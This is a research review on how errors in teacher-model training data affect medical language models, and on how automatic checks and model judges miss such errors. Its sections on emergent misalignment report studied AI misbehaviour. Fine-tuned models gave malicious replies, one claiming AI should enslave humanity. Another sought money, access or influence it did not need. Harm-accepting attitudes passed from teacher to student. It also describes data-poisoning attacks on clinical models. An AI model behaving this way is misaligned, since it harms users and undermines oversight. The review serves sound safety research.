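With more neutral instructions, accuracy was within about a point of the first row, so the instruction to reason toward the answer caused most of the drop. Solutions written under that instruction tended to state the answer early and then justify it. The students learned to do the same, which is little use on new problems when they aren't given the answer.

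Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, so a developer of a medical model might not notice this kind of damage from exam scores. Removing the hinted traces seems to do little harm, since the student trained without them still got 76.0 percent correct, compared with 73.4 percent for the original model.

### Which students got worse

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger student models and two other model families. The table shows results on samples of 500 MedQA questions, with one answer per question.

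| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False steps before | False steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

The increase was much smaller in the larger Qwen3 students, perhaps because they knew more of the facts the explanations required. But it was no smaller with 32 billion parameters than with 14 billion, so we can't tell from these results whether an even larger student would avoid the problem.

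Mistral-7B improved on both measures. Many of its steps were false before training, so the teacher's text may have supplied basic knowledge it lacked. The drop in false steps may be smaller than measured, because Kimi-K2.6 labeled 14.9 percent of the model's steps uncertain after training, compared with 0.1 percent before. If all of those steps were false, the error rate would be about 57 percent, the same as before training.

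The effect also nearly vanished on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.6 percent, and the share of false steps fell from 9.2 to 8.6 percent. The student model could already answer most of the questions, and the short explanations were closely tied to the answers.

The student trained on MedQA did worse on other medical tests. Its accuracy on MedMCQA didn't improve (59.6 percent before training and 59.4 after), but the share of false steps in its explanations rose from 32.2 to 49.5 percent. On MedBullets5, a set of clinical cases, accuracy rose by four points, but the share of false steps rose by 13 points.

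When the smaller Qwen3-14B wrote the traces, the Qwen3-8B student's voted accuracy rose to 78.8 percent and its false steps to 41.1 percent. With the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2, both increases were about twice as large, so using a stronger teacher didn't prevent false steps. This doesn't prove that stronger teachers generally produce worse explanations, because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the student and its text may have been easier to imitate accurately.

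*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) seems to contradict the audit. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on the medical traces behind HuatuoGPT-o1 and used GPT-4o to compare each step with medical textbooks. The share of steps that matched rose from 49.7 to 63.4 percent. One plausible explanation is that Qwen2.5-7B started with less medical knowledge, as Mistral-7B did. The two studies also used different teachers and checking methods, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the cause.

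Reasoning from clinicians may help too. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) extracted the reasons for diagnoses from published case reports and had each student model rewrite them as a reasoning trace, without adding information. After training on these traces, the students diagnosed more cases correctly and mentioned more of the clinicians' reasons. With this method, the student doesn't have to imitate a stronger model's style. But a student that mentions more correct reasons can also make more false claims, so researchers would need to count both.

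### How much depends on the judge

The absolute error rates depend heavily on who judges the steps and how researchers divide the text. When Jiang and colleagues divided the traces into groups of sentences instead of the original steps, the error rates were 60.1 percent before training and 77.5 percent after. Each group could contain several claims and was marked false if any one of them was false. The audit doesn't show that half of the student's medical claims were false, but the increase in errors after training persisted across several checks.

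| Change to the audit | False steps before training | False steps after training |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the exam's answer from the judge | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Rewrite the original student's steps as prose and the trained student's as an outline | 26.1% | 47.7% |
| Use GLM-4-32B as the judge | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Use Hunyuan-A13B as the judge | 18.2% | 26.0% |

The last two rows are weaker evidence because those judges labeled most steps uncertain. Counting every uncertain step as correct would reduce the increase to 1.6 points with GLM-4-32B and 0.25 with Hunyuan-A13B. Kimi-K2.6 labeled far fewer steps uncertain, and its gap stayed at about 18 points whether the uncertain steps counted as correct or false.

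When the judge was given the exam's answer, the error rate for steps that proposed or compared diagnoses doubled from 31 to 62 percent. The rate rose only from 33 to 43 percent when the answer was hidden, and that increase was not statistically clear. The judge may have been marking some reasonable diagnoses as false because they weren't the exam's answer.

Jiang and colleagues trained each student only once, and no independent team has published a replication. They also didn't find a training method that prevents the problem. Removing the hinted traces helped, but 46.1 percent of that student's steps were still false, up from 31.0 percent before training. *CausalOPD* (2026) proposes focusing training on the first wrong step in a student's reasoning. Its evaluation scores the reasoning separately from the conclusion, using reference explanations that professionals checked and repaired, so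 it can detect a false step even when the diagnosis is right.

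## How much wrong data does harm, and what else it changes

Reviewing training data takes time, so developers need to know how much harm a given share of wrong items does. Researchers can measure this by corrupting a known share of the data, keeping everything else the same, and retraining the model. This is easiest in medical imaging, where they can switch a label such as "fluid around the lung" from present to absent.

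### Corrupting a known share of the labels

Raghaw, Dar and colleagues (2026), in *CliQ-RRG*, built a program that writes reports on chest X-rays. It uses disease labels to learn which images and reports belong together. The researchers corrupted up to 30 percent of these labels and measured how well its reports matched radiologists' reports. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Labels corrupted | Disease classification (F1) | Match in wording (BLEU-4) | Match in clinical findings (RadGraph-F1) |
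|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.505 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| 10% | 0.481 | 0.271 | 0.314 |
| 20% | 0.446 | 0.252 | 0.291 |
| 30% | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.256 |

The damage accelerated as the share of corrupted labels rose. Going from 0 to 10 percent lowered the match in clinical findings by 0.011, while going from 20 to 30 percent lowered it by 0.035. Raghaw and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between training runs, but in a separate experiment the full program's wording score varied by only about 0.002 over five runs, so the decline is probably real. The 0 percent baseline already contained many errors, because its labels came from the program's own disease classifier.

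The kind of error can matter as much as the number of errors. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026, *GreenRFM*) trained a model to recognize diseases in CT scans, using labels that a language model had extracted from radiologists' reports. Each label was present, absent or uncertain. The researchers then corrupted the labels, either by changing the uncertain ones to present or absent, or by flipping labels at random. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a scan with a disease above one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

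| Change to the labels | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.856 |
| Every uncertain label becomes "absent" | 0.828 |
| Every uncertain label becomes "present" | 0.785 |
| Every uncertain label becomes one or the other at random | 0.770 |
| 40% of labels flipped | 0.529 |
| All labels flipped | 0.135 |

Randomly flipping labels is so destructive partly because most diseases are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a disease. Flipping 40 percent of the labels leaves 60 of those scans marked "present", but it also marks 360 healthy scans "present". Only 14 percent of the scans marked "present" now show the disease, compared with 7 percent of those marked "absent", so the model has very little left to learn from. If every label is flipped, the model learns to mark diseased scans "absent" and healthy scans "present".

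The language model's real mistakes were much milder than random flips. When a radiologist checked 565 of its labels, only three were clear false positives. More often, it marked a finding as "uncertain" when the radiologist considered it present, and training ignored uncertain labels. A model trained on these labels scored slightly higher than one trained on curated labels (0.874 compared with 0.858). This is good evidence that model-written labels can be safe to use when the labeler can abstain. A teacher model writing a full explanation usually has to fill in every step, so its mistakes are less likely to be omissions that training can ignore.

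### When later training repairs the damage

Bad labels may also matter less if the model is later trained on good ones. In *Good Enough?*, Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (2025) studied models that outline organs in CT scans. They replaced the original outlines in four datasets with the predictions of seven existing models, rather than adding artificial errors. The best predictions scored 84 to 95 out of 100 for overlap with the originals, and the worst scored 39 on the largest dataset.

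Models tested straight after this training did clearly better with better outlines, but the benefit leveled off once the outlines were good. In the largest dataset, which had 5,200 scans, it leveled off early, so having more data seemed to make up for some of the errors.

The result was different when Jaus and colleagues used the flawed outlines only for pretraining, an early, general stage of training, and then fine-tuned each model on a separate dataset with clean outlines. Pretraining usually helped, and they found no evidence that outline quality mattered, as even the worst set produced models about as good as the others. The researchers suggest that pretraining mostly teaches general structure, and that experts should spend their time on the fine-tuning dataset.

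This could be an attractive way to train medical language models, first on millions of unreviewed items and then on a small set from clinicians. But the clean outlines in this experiment covered every organ in the final test, and a few thousand clinician-written answers can't cover every drug and disease. A model could keep a wrong dose it learned in the first stage if nothing in the second stage contradicts it. The data in the final stage also has to be clean, and human answer keys don't guarantee that if the teacher model still writes the explanations, as it did for MedPsy.

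Imaging experiments show that the type of error, the amount of data and the order of training can change the effect of wrong labels, but they can't establish a safe error rate for instruction data. An image label is a single choice, while a medical answer can contain a dozen claims, some true and some false. Language models also start with medical knowledge that can contradict or support a false claim.

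Some evidence from text suggests that the content of an error matters more than its form. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) added wrong labels, grammar mistakes and typing errors to the training data of three older model families. Wrong labels consistently did the most damage, while grammar mistakes and typing errors occasionally helped a little. Teacher models make few typing errors, so the mistakes in their text tend to be errors of content, which are more damaging.

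### Harmful medical advice at known doses

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) comes closer to the situation of a medical model trained on a stronger model's answers. The training set had 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers and kept the questions and the amount of training the same. Each fine-tuned model then answered 240 new medical questions. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with and without this step.

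| Harmful answers in training | Harmful replies, Qwen without reasoning | Harmful replies, Qwen with reasoning | Harmful replies, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 8% | 0% | not tested |
| 50% | 25% | 0% | not tested |
| 75% | 42% | 2% | 26% |
| 90% | 51% | 4% | 40% |
| 100% | 54% | 7% | 53% |

These rates are underestimates, because the model judge that labeled the replies flagged only 77 percent of answers known to be harmful. Correcting for this would raise Qwen's rate without reasoning to about 10 percent at the lowest dose and 70 percent at the highest. Even with this correction, Qwen gave harmful advice less often than its training data did, probably because of the medical knowledge it already had.

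Kaplan's doses are percentages of the whole dataset, so a low dose can still be dangerous when the errors are systematic. If a teacher recommends azithromycin in every answer about uncomplicated gonorrhea, the dose for that disease is 100 percent, even if those answers make up only a thousandth of the dataset.

After training on data in which 75 percent of the answers were harmful, the same model gave harmful advice 42 percent of the time without reasoning and 2 percent of the time with it. A developer who tested the model only with reasoning could conclude that the bad data had done almost no harm, and a hospital that later turned reasoning off to save money would get a much more dangerous model.

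Reasoning may not protect a typical student model trained on medical data. Kaplan's training examples contained only questions and answers, so they may have changed the model's direct answers more than its reasoning. Many medical datasets also include the teacher's reasoning traces, so a student trained on them would also learn any flawed reasoning. Kaplan suggests training on the same answers with reasoning included to see whether the protection disappears.

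### Deliberate misinformation

In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates training data to make a model misbehave. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that models trained on public web content are vulnerable to this. The harmful share of the data can be far smaller than a quarter. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues found that medical misinformation did measurable damage even when it made up a very small share of the pretraining data.

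This can be consistent with the finding that flawed outlines did no lasting harm in pretraining, because the organ models later trained on clean examples of exactly what the test measured. An attacker can also concentrate false claims on a few topics, which ordinary labeling errors may not do.

The finding partly applies to unintentional errors, because a teacher model that repeats one outdated recommendation thousands of times could have a similar effect on that topic. But an attacker can choose the most damaging claims, so the share of text an attacker needs is not a good estimate of how many unintentional errors a dataset can contain without doing harm.

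### Bad advice can change unrelated behavior

Wrong data can also affect how a model behaves outside medicine. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. The model then gave malicious replies to some questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model harmful more broadly.

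Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For health and several other subjects, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and three versions of the answers: correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on each version and asked it 44 unrelated questions. Both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly harmful, while correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers were slightly worse on average than the obviously wrong ones. For example, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

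When the researchers mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, the threshold was 75 percent. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model that is strongest when the model processes quotes from morally questionable characters. This activity rose substantially when only 5 percent of the health answers were wrong, although the model's replies still seemed normal.

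The pattern suggests how the effect might work. From its original training text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Making the model act more like a malicious character is one way to make bad medical advice more likely, so fine-tuning can strengthen that character as a whole. Wang and colleagues found causal evidence for this. The original GPT-4o gave harmful replies when they artificially increased the activity, and the misaligned models became less harmful when they reduced it.

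In Kaplan's experiment, training on bad medical advice made Qwen more likely to seek money, access or influence it didn't need. Without reasoning, Qwen declined offers of these 15 percentage points less often after training on 50 percent harmful answers than after training on correct ones, and 43 points less often after training on only harmful answers. With 25 percent harmful answers, the drop was 5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

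After training on correct medical advice, Qwen without reasoning also refused harmful requests less often than the original model, by 31 percentage points. Kaplan hadn't planned this comparison and used only 35 requests, so the result needs confirmation, but it is a reason to test a medical model's general behavior even when its training data is accurate.

### How common the broader effect is

Researchers disagree about how easily emergent misalignment occurs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found it in all four models tested after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90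 percent of the task performance.

Mixing in ordinary data can weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two small models on data that was half bad advice and half general chat. Bad medical advice caused almost no broad misalignment in either model, but risky financial advice caused it in one of them, at a rate of 18 percent. The studies differ in the model, the length of training and what else is in the data, so their results are compatible if the effect depends on these three things.

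Misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and briefly trained it on correct health advice, which lowered its rate of misaligned replies to 0.5 percent. But it was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code was. By analogy, a little good data on any subject might restore a medical model's general behavior without correcting its mistakes about drugs.

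### Does an honest mistake have the same effect?

These experiments used deliberately wrong answers, which the student model could often identify as wrong. But when a teacher model makes an unintended error, the student model may already make the same error.

Intent seems to matter, at least when the student can infer it. Kaplan notes that the insecure code in Betley and colleagues' experiment had little effect when the request gave an educational reason for it. The text of a wrong answer might also carry traces of the instruction to write something bad. Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model wrote its own answers and was rewarded for wrong ones. The model still became misaligned, so the effect doesn't require text from a teacher that was told to mislead, although the researchers deliberately rewarded wrong answers.

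In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In math, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent at the mildest level to over 60 percent at the most extreme. In all four subjects, the more strongly the model had disbelieved the answers before training, the more misaligned it became.

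Extreme answers are both harder to believe and stranger, so this result alone can't separate the effect of belief from the effect of strangeness. A second experiment came closer by teaching the same false fact in two ways. For each of 12 news events, one set of training answers asserted a false outcome, and another described a world in which that outcome had happened, along with its consequences. A measurement of the model's internal activity indicated stronger belief in the second version, which caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

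If this applies to medicine, the effect of the outdated gonorrhea treatment could depend on what the student had already learned. A student that had learned to add azithromycin would keep giving dangerous advice but would probably not become more malicious. If it had learned the current guideline, it would have to learn to contradict it, which is closer to the experiment. A correct update could create the same kind of conflict in a student that had learned the old guideline, so it might help to explain why the guideline changed as well as give the new answer. This is conjecture, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested neither medical facts nor true updates.

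There is strong evidence that a student model can learn a teacher's unintended errors, but only weak evidence that those errors make it broadly harmful. The lowest share of bad health advice that visibly caused misalignment was 25 percent. The clinician who checked *MeditronFO* found unsafe recommendations in about 7 percent of items, and those were not written to mislead. None of these experiments trained a student on a real teacher's unintended medical errors and then tested the student's general behavior.

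### Attitudes that pass through correct answers

A teacher model can influence a student even when the teacher's answers are correct. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people to reach a goal, and another to avoid that risk. Both versions and the original model then answered ordinary science and math questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, used the same questions for every teacher, and trained students from other model families or generations on those answers.

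The students then played an AI agent that had to choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the risk.

| Model | Harm-accepting version | Original version | Harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Student, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Student, Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

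The students also became better at the science questions. A third student showed the same pattern. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and it didn't consistently change how often students complied with harmful requests.

Part of the signal was in small choices of wording. Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same partly written answers and found that the teachers would choose a different next word or word fragment in about 2 percent of places. Excluding those places from training reduced the gap between the two groups of students by 29 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 59 percent for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the gap. Neither did further training on examples of safer and less safe replies, although this made the students more careful overall.

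In another test, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them, using reverse KL. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often, so reverse KL doesn't reliably stop a general tendency from passing from teacher to student.

Tang and Yen deliberately gave their teacher models opposite attitudes, and the differences between ordinary teachers may be smaller or harder to pass on. They also didn't test medical decisions. A teacher's tendency to order too many scans, or to dismiss vague symptoms, could plausibly spread in the same way, but nobody has shown this. If it did, a clinician who read the answers one at a time would find nothing to correct. Developers would have to compare the decisions of student models trained by different teachers to notice the tendency.

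## What automatic checks and model-graded tests miss

Few developers can pay clinicians to read half a million training items, so most use automatic checks to clean the data and, later, to test the student model. Each check compares an answer with a reference, such as a label, a set of rules or another model's output, and can catch only the errors that show up in that comparison.

| Check | What it compares | What it catches | What passes |
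|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | The teacher's chosen option and a reference label | Answers that end on a different option | False explanations, and wrong labels that the teacher can reproduce |
| Voting | Several answers from the same model | Random errors | Errors the model repeats |
| Rule checker | The reasoning and written medical rules | Steps that break a rule | Errors the rules don't cover |
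| Model judge | The answer and the judge's own knowledge, or a record | Many visible mistakes | Omissions, and mistakes the judge would also make |
| Physician-written criteria | A reply and a list of things it should or shouldn't contain | Missing advice | False statements that no criterion covers |

### Rejection sampling

For *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer each multiple-choice question eight times and dropped the question if no answer matched the reference label.

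| Who supplied the label | No match in eight attempts | Every recorded attempt chose the same other option |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, for exam-style questions | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with a guideline to work from | 8.2% | 6.2% |

A test that requires only one of eight attempts to match the label can easily accept a wrong label. If the teacher chooses the wrongly labeled option in only one attempt out of ten, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. If the teacher guesses at random among four options, the chance is 90 percent. The developer then trains the student on a matching attempt, which argues for the wrong option, and discards the attempts that disagreed.

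Checking whether an answer matches its label doesn't test whether the label is correct. This is a small problem when people wrote the labels, because most of those labels are correct. But when gpt-oss-120b wrote the label, a match shows only that the model gave the same answer twice.

The last column of the table suggests that many of the teacher's errors are systematic. In roughly four out of five dropped questions, the model chose the same "wrong" option in every recorded attempt, so more attempts would have kept few of them in the dataset. Its errors on questions it labeled itself are probably just as consistent.

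The filter may also remove some of the most useful guideline questions. If the eight attempts were based only on the question, a consistent mismatch could mean that the guideline contradicts what the model had already learned. About 8,800 guideline questions had such a mismatch. Some were bad questions, but others may have contained the corrections that the guidelines could have supplied.

Checking the labels with a second model is a more independent test. Qwen3.8-27B never reached the label on 7.2 percent of the exam-style questions that gpt-oss-120b had written and labeled, a slightly smaller share than for gpt-oss-120b itself. This is mildly reassuring, because if the labels were full of errors peculiar to gpt-oss-120b, another model should have failed to reach them more often. It doesn't rule out errors that both models make.

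### Grounding in guidelines and medical terms

Developers can also give the teacher a trusted source, which should prevent errors instead of filtering them out afterward. In *MeditronFO*, however, two model judges flagged factual errors more often in guideline-based items than in exam-style items that gpt-oss-120b wrote without a document. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B each checked about 200 items from every part of the final dataset. They flagged 14.0 and 13.1 percent of the guideline items, compared with 9.5 and 6.5 percent of the exam-style items.

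These flags are opinions, and a judge that relies on memory could flag correct advice from an unfamiliar guideline. But the clinician who audited the earlier version found two factual errors in the guideline items and two in the exam-style ones, so neither check provides evidence that the guidelines reduced factual errors.

Semantic Anchor-Guided Evolution (SAGE) generates data from a much smaller source. Li and colleagues gave a four-billion-parameter model the definition of one term from the MeSH subject list and had it write a question about that term. A program picked out the medical terms in the new question, and the model combined several of them into a patient case. The model then answered each question three more times, and Li and colleagues kept the question if the majority of those answers matched the original.

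Li and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors can pass this vote. They also tried having the small model check its answers against the MeSH definitions. Student models trained on the resulting data averaged 64.5 percent on five medical tests, compared with 68.1 percent for the standard version of SAGE. They attribute the lower average to small models' inability to detect subtle contradictions.

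One of the paper's examples contains an error that a vote can't catch. A generated question about chronic pain mentioned the dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells beside the spinal cord. The next list of terms included ganglion cysts, probably because the program that finds terms matches words. The model then wrote a case about a woman with a lump on her wrist and correctly diagnosed a ganglion cyst. But its explanation traces the cyst to "the ganglia of the tendon sheaths", and tendon sheaths have no ganglia. Even if every voter chose the right diagnosis, this mistake could remain in the training data.

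### Checking the reasoning against written rules

A stricter method is to write medical knowledge down as rules and check each stage of the reasoning against them. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *DiagLoop*, did this for industrial faults and for 49 clinical conditions. Their method has four steps:

1. Developers write rules that connect each condition to its symptoms, based on clinical guidelines.
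2. A teacher model receives a diagnosis and writes a case to fit it, with the reasoning from symptoms to cause.
3. A checker matches phrases in the case to entries in the rules, and looks up whether the findings fit the diagnosis and whether the reasoning has excluded similar diseases.
4. The teacher revises cases that fail, and developers discard those it can't repair.

Starting from the diagnosis makes the teacher model's task easier. When it had to work out the diagnosis, its reasoning passed every check in 38 percent of the clinical cases. When it started with the diagnosis and wrote the case around it, 75 percent of first drafts passed. A teacher writing its own case can choose symptoms that support the diagnosis, which it can't do when it is shown the answer to an existing question it can't solve.

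Experts audited 1,500 scenarios to measure the checker's errors. Among clinical scenarios, it wrongly accepted 5.1 percent and wrongly rejected 8.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that the checker raised the share of clinical scenarios that experts considered valid by 6.4 percentage points compared with a filter that tested only whether answers agreed. Student models trained on the checked scenarios got every stage of the reasoning right in 64.8 percent of test cases, compared with 61.8 percent for those trained on the filtered ones.

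Additional training aimed at the student's weak points raised the share of test cases in which it got every stage right to 70.2 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed more of the cases correctly (82.3 percent, compared with the student's 79.8 percent) but got every stage right in only 57.1 percent. On 100 real case reports, experts judged the student's full reasoning correct in 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for a student that had only the first round of training on checked scenarios.

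This is good evidence that an automatic check can improve explanations as well as final answers when it can compare them with detailed knowledge. But people have to write that knowledge down and keep it current. If a rule still recommended azithromycin for every case of gonorrhea, the checker would accept the outdated advice and could reject the correction. The checker also can't evaluate advice that depends on facts missing from the rules, such as whether a clinic has a scanner.

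### Model judges as a screen

A model judge can assess a whole explanation without predefined rules. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had their two model judges check the same 60 items that the clinician checked.

| What the clinician decided | Items | Flagged by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Flagged by Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Invented information | 4 | 1 | 1 |
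| Ambiguous question | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Rejected the item | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted the item | 50 | 17 | 11 |

The first four rows count an error only if the judge flagged the same kind of problem. The last two rows use a coarser screen, which flags an item if the judge gives it a negative score on any of five criteria, such as safety or clarity. The judges were much better at noticing that something was wrong than at identifying the problem.

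The coarse screen could save clinicians time. If they read only the 26 items that Gemini flagged, they would do 43 percent of the reading and see nine of the ten bad items. Deleting all 26 automatically would remove those nine but also lose 17 good items. Because there were only ten bad items, the true share that the screen catches could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 98 percent.

On the final dataset, the same screen flagged only 12.2 percent of items with Gemini and 9.7 percent with Gemma. The developers had cleaned this dataset further, and it has a different mix of questions.

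Screening becomes less efficient as errors become rarer, because a larger share of the warnings are false alarms. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured this with AI agents that look up patients' records and place orders. Ghafouri copied correct runs and inserted one error into each copy, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient. Six freely downloadable models then judged the originals and the 416 faulty copies. If 5 percent of runs contained an error, 63 percent of the best judge's warnings would be real, compared with only 25 percent if 1 percent of runs did.

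The judges' success depended heavily on the information they were given. With only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56 percent of the correct runs and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. With the agent's actions, its reasoning and the patient's records, they flagged faulty runs about 75 percentage points more often than correct ones. A judge given only a training question and its answer is similarly limited when the error concerns a fact it would have to look up.

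Misreported values were the hardest errors to detect, even when the judges had the full record. If an agent wrote a blood test result that contradicted the record, the judges flagged it only about half the time. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations in which judges had called a run safe, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged a contradiction with the record. Medical training didn't reliably help. MedGemma, a medical model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

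Model judges are also weak at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight judge designs on notes that AI tools draft from conversations between doctors and patients. Each judge scored a correct note and a flawed copy, which should receive the lower score. On a measure of how well the judges did this, where 0.5 is chance, they achieved 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. A judge checking training data could similarly pass an answer that recommends the right drug but leaves out a dangerous interaction.

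A model judge can also be far too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a model judge rated 44 percent of 120 clinical answers unsafe, while the majority of three physicians rated 6.7 percent unsafe. The judge flagged every answer the physician majority considered unsafe, but that majority agreed with only 15 percent of its flags. A developer who used it to filter training data would discard almost half the answers, many of them good.

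### Why a second model often repeats the mistake

Using several judges helps less when their mistakes overlap, a problem researchers call correlated errors. Suppose two judges each catch half of a dataset's factual errors. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss a quarter of the errors, so together they catch 75 percent. If they always miss the same errors, together they still catch only 50 percent.

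*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

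This can distort a judge's marks. A judge that treats a wrong answer as correct will accept that answer from a student and reject the right one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated stronger ones. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) similarly warns that a GPT-based judge may give high marks to GPT-written text containing errors that GPT models generally fail to recognize.

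Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which output probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no reasoning. The comparison used nine collections of human-rated text, including health conversations. For the wrong verdicts that one decision model gave most confidently, the language models gave the same verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors. Some of the overlap may come from the human raters following conventions that were unavailable to the judges, and most of the material wasn't medical.

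There is also evidence for using a second model as a judge. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question, and found that different models rarely share them. One plausible reason is that a free-text question can have many wrong answers, while a multiple-choice question has so few wrong options that two mistaken models often choose the same one. Medical explanations are free text, so a judge from another model family may catch errors that a judge from the teacher's own family would miss.

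In the same study, errors that varied between attempts became rarer as Qwen and Llama models grew, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this also holds for current teacher models, using a larger one would mostly remove the random errors that voting can already catch. However, newer GPT-5 versions did avoid some repeated medical mistakes.

In Ghafouri's experiment, combining all six judges barely helped. Together they flagged faulty runs about 85 percentage points more often than correct ones, compared with 81 for the best single judge. Adding a program with fixed rules helped more. A majority vote of the judges caught 87 percent of the errors and the program caught 71 percent, but the two combined caught 97 percent. The program detected skipped tests and unsubmitted orders that some judges missed, while the judges detected wrong units and codes that the program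 didn't check. The combination could also raise more false alarms, so a developer would have to measure those too.

### Testing a student against model-written labels

Errors in a teacher model's labels can also make a test misleading. Suppose a model checks 10,000 people for a disease that 5 percent of them have. Its sensitivity is 100 percent, so it finds all 500 people with the disease. Its specificity is 95 percent, so it wrongly labels 475 of the other 9,500 people as ill. Developers then treat its 975 positive labels as the truth and use them to score three other models.

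| Model being tested | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student that copies the labeler exactly | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| An independent model | 90% | 90% | 51% | 90% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% |

The copying student gets a perfect score, although only 500 of its 975 positive results (51 percent) are true. The perfect model appears to miss almost half of the patients, because the test counts the labeler's 475 false positives as missed cases.

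The independent model finds 450 of the 500 patients. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people, including about 48 of the 475 who have false labels. The test counts these 48 mistakes as successes, so the model's apparent sensitivity is (450 + 47.5) / 975, or 51 percent. In general, if the two models' errors are independent among people with the disease and among people without it:

apparent sensitivity = [p·s·a + (1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − b)] / [p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

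- p is the share of people who have the disease.
- s and c are the tested model's true sensitivity and specificity.
- a and b are the labeler's sensitivity and specificity.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this problem for labels that language models extract from radiology reports. At 10 percent prevalence, a labeler with perfect sensitivity but 90 percent specificity made a perfect diagnostic model appear to have a sensitivity of about 53 percent. (The abstract gives this result for a labeler specificity of 95 percent, but the formula above gives 69 percent for that value.) When the disease is common, the model's apparent specificity falls instead. At 90 percent prevalence, a labeler that missed a tenth of the cases made a perfect model appear to have a specificity of 53 percent.

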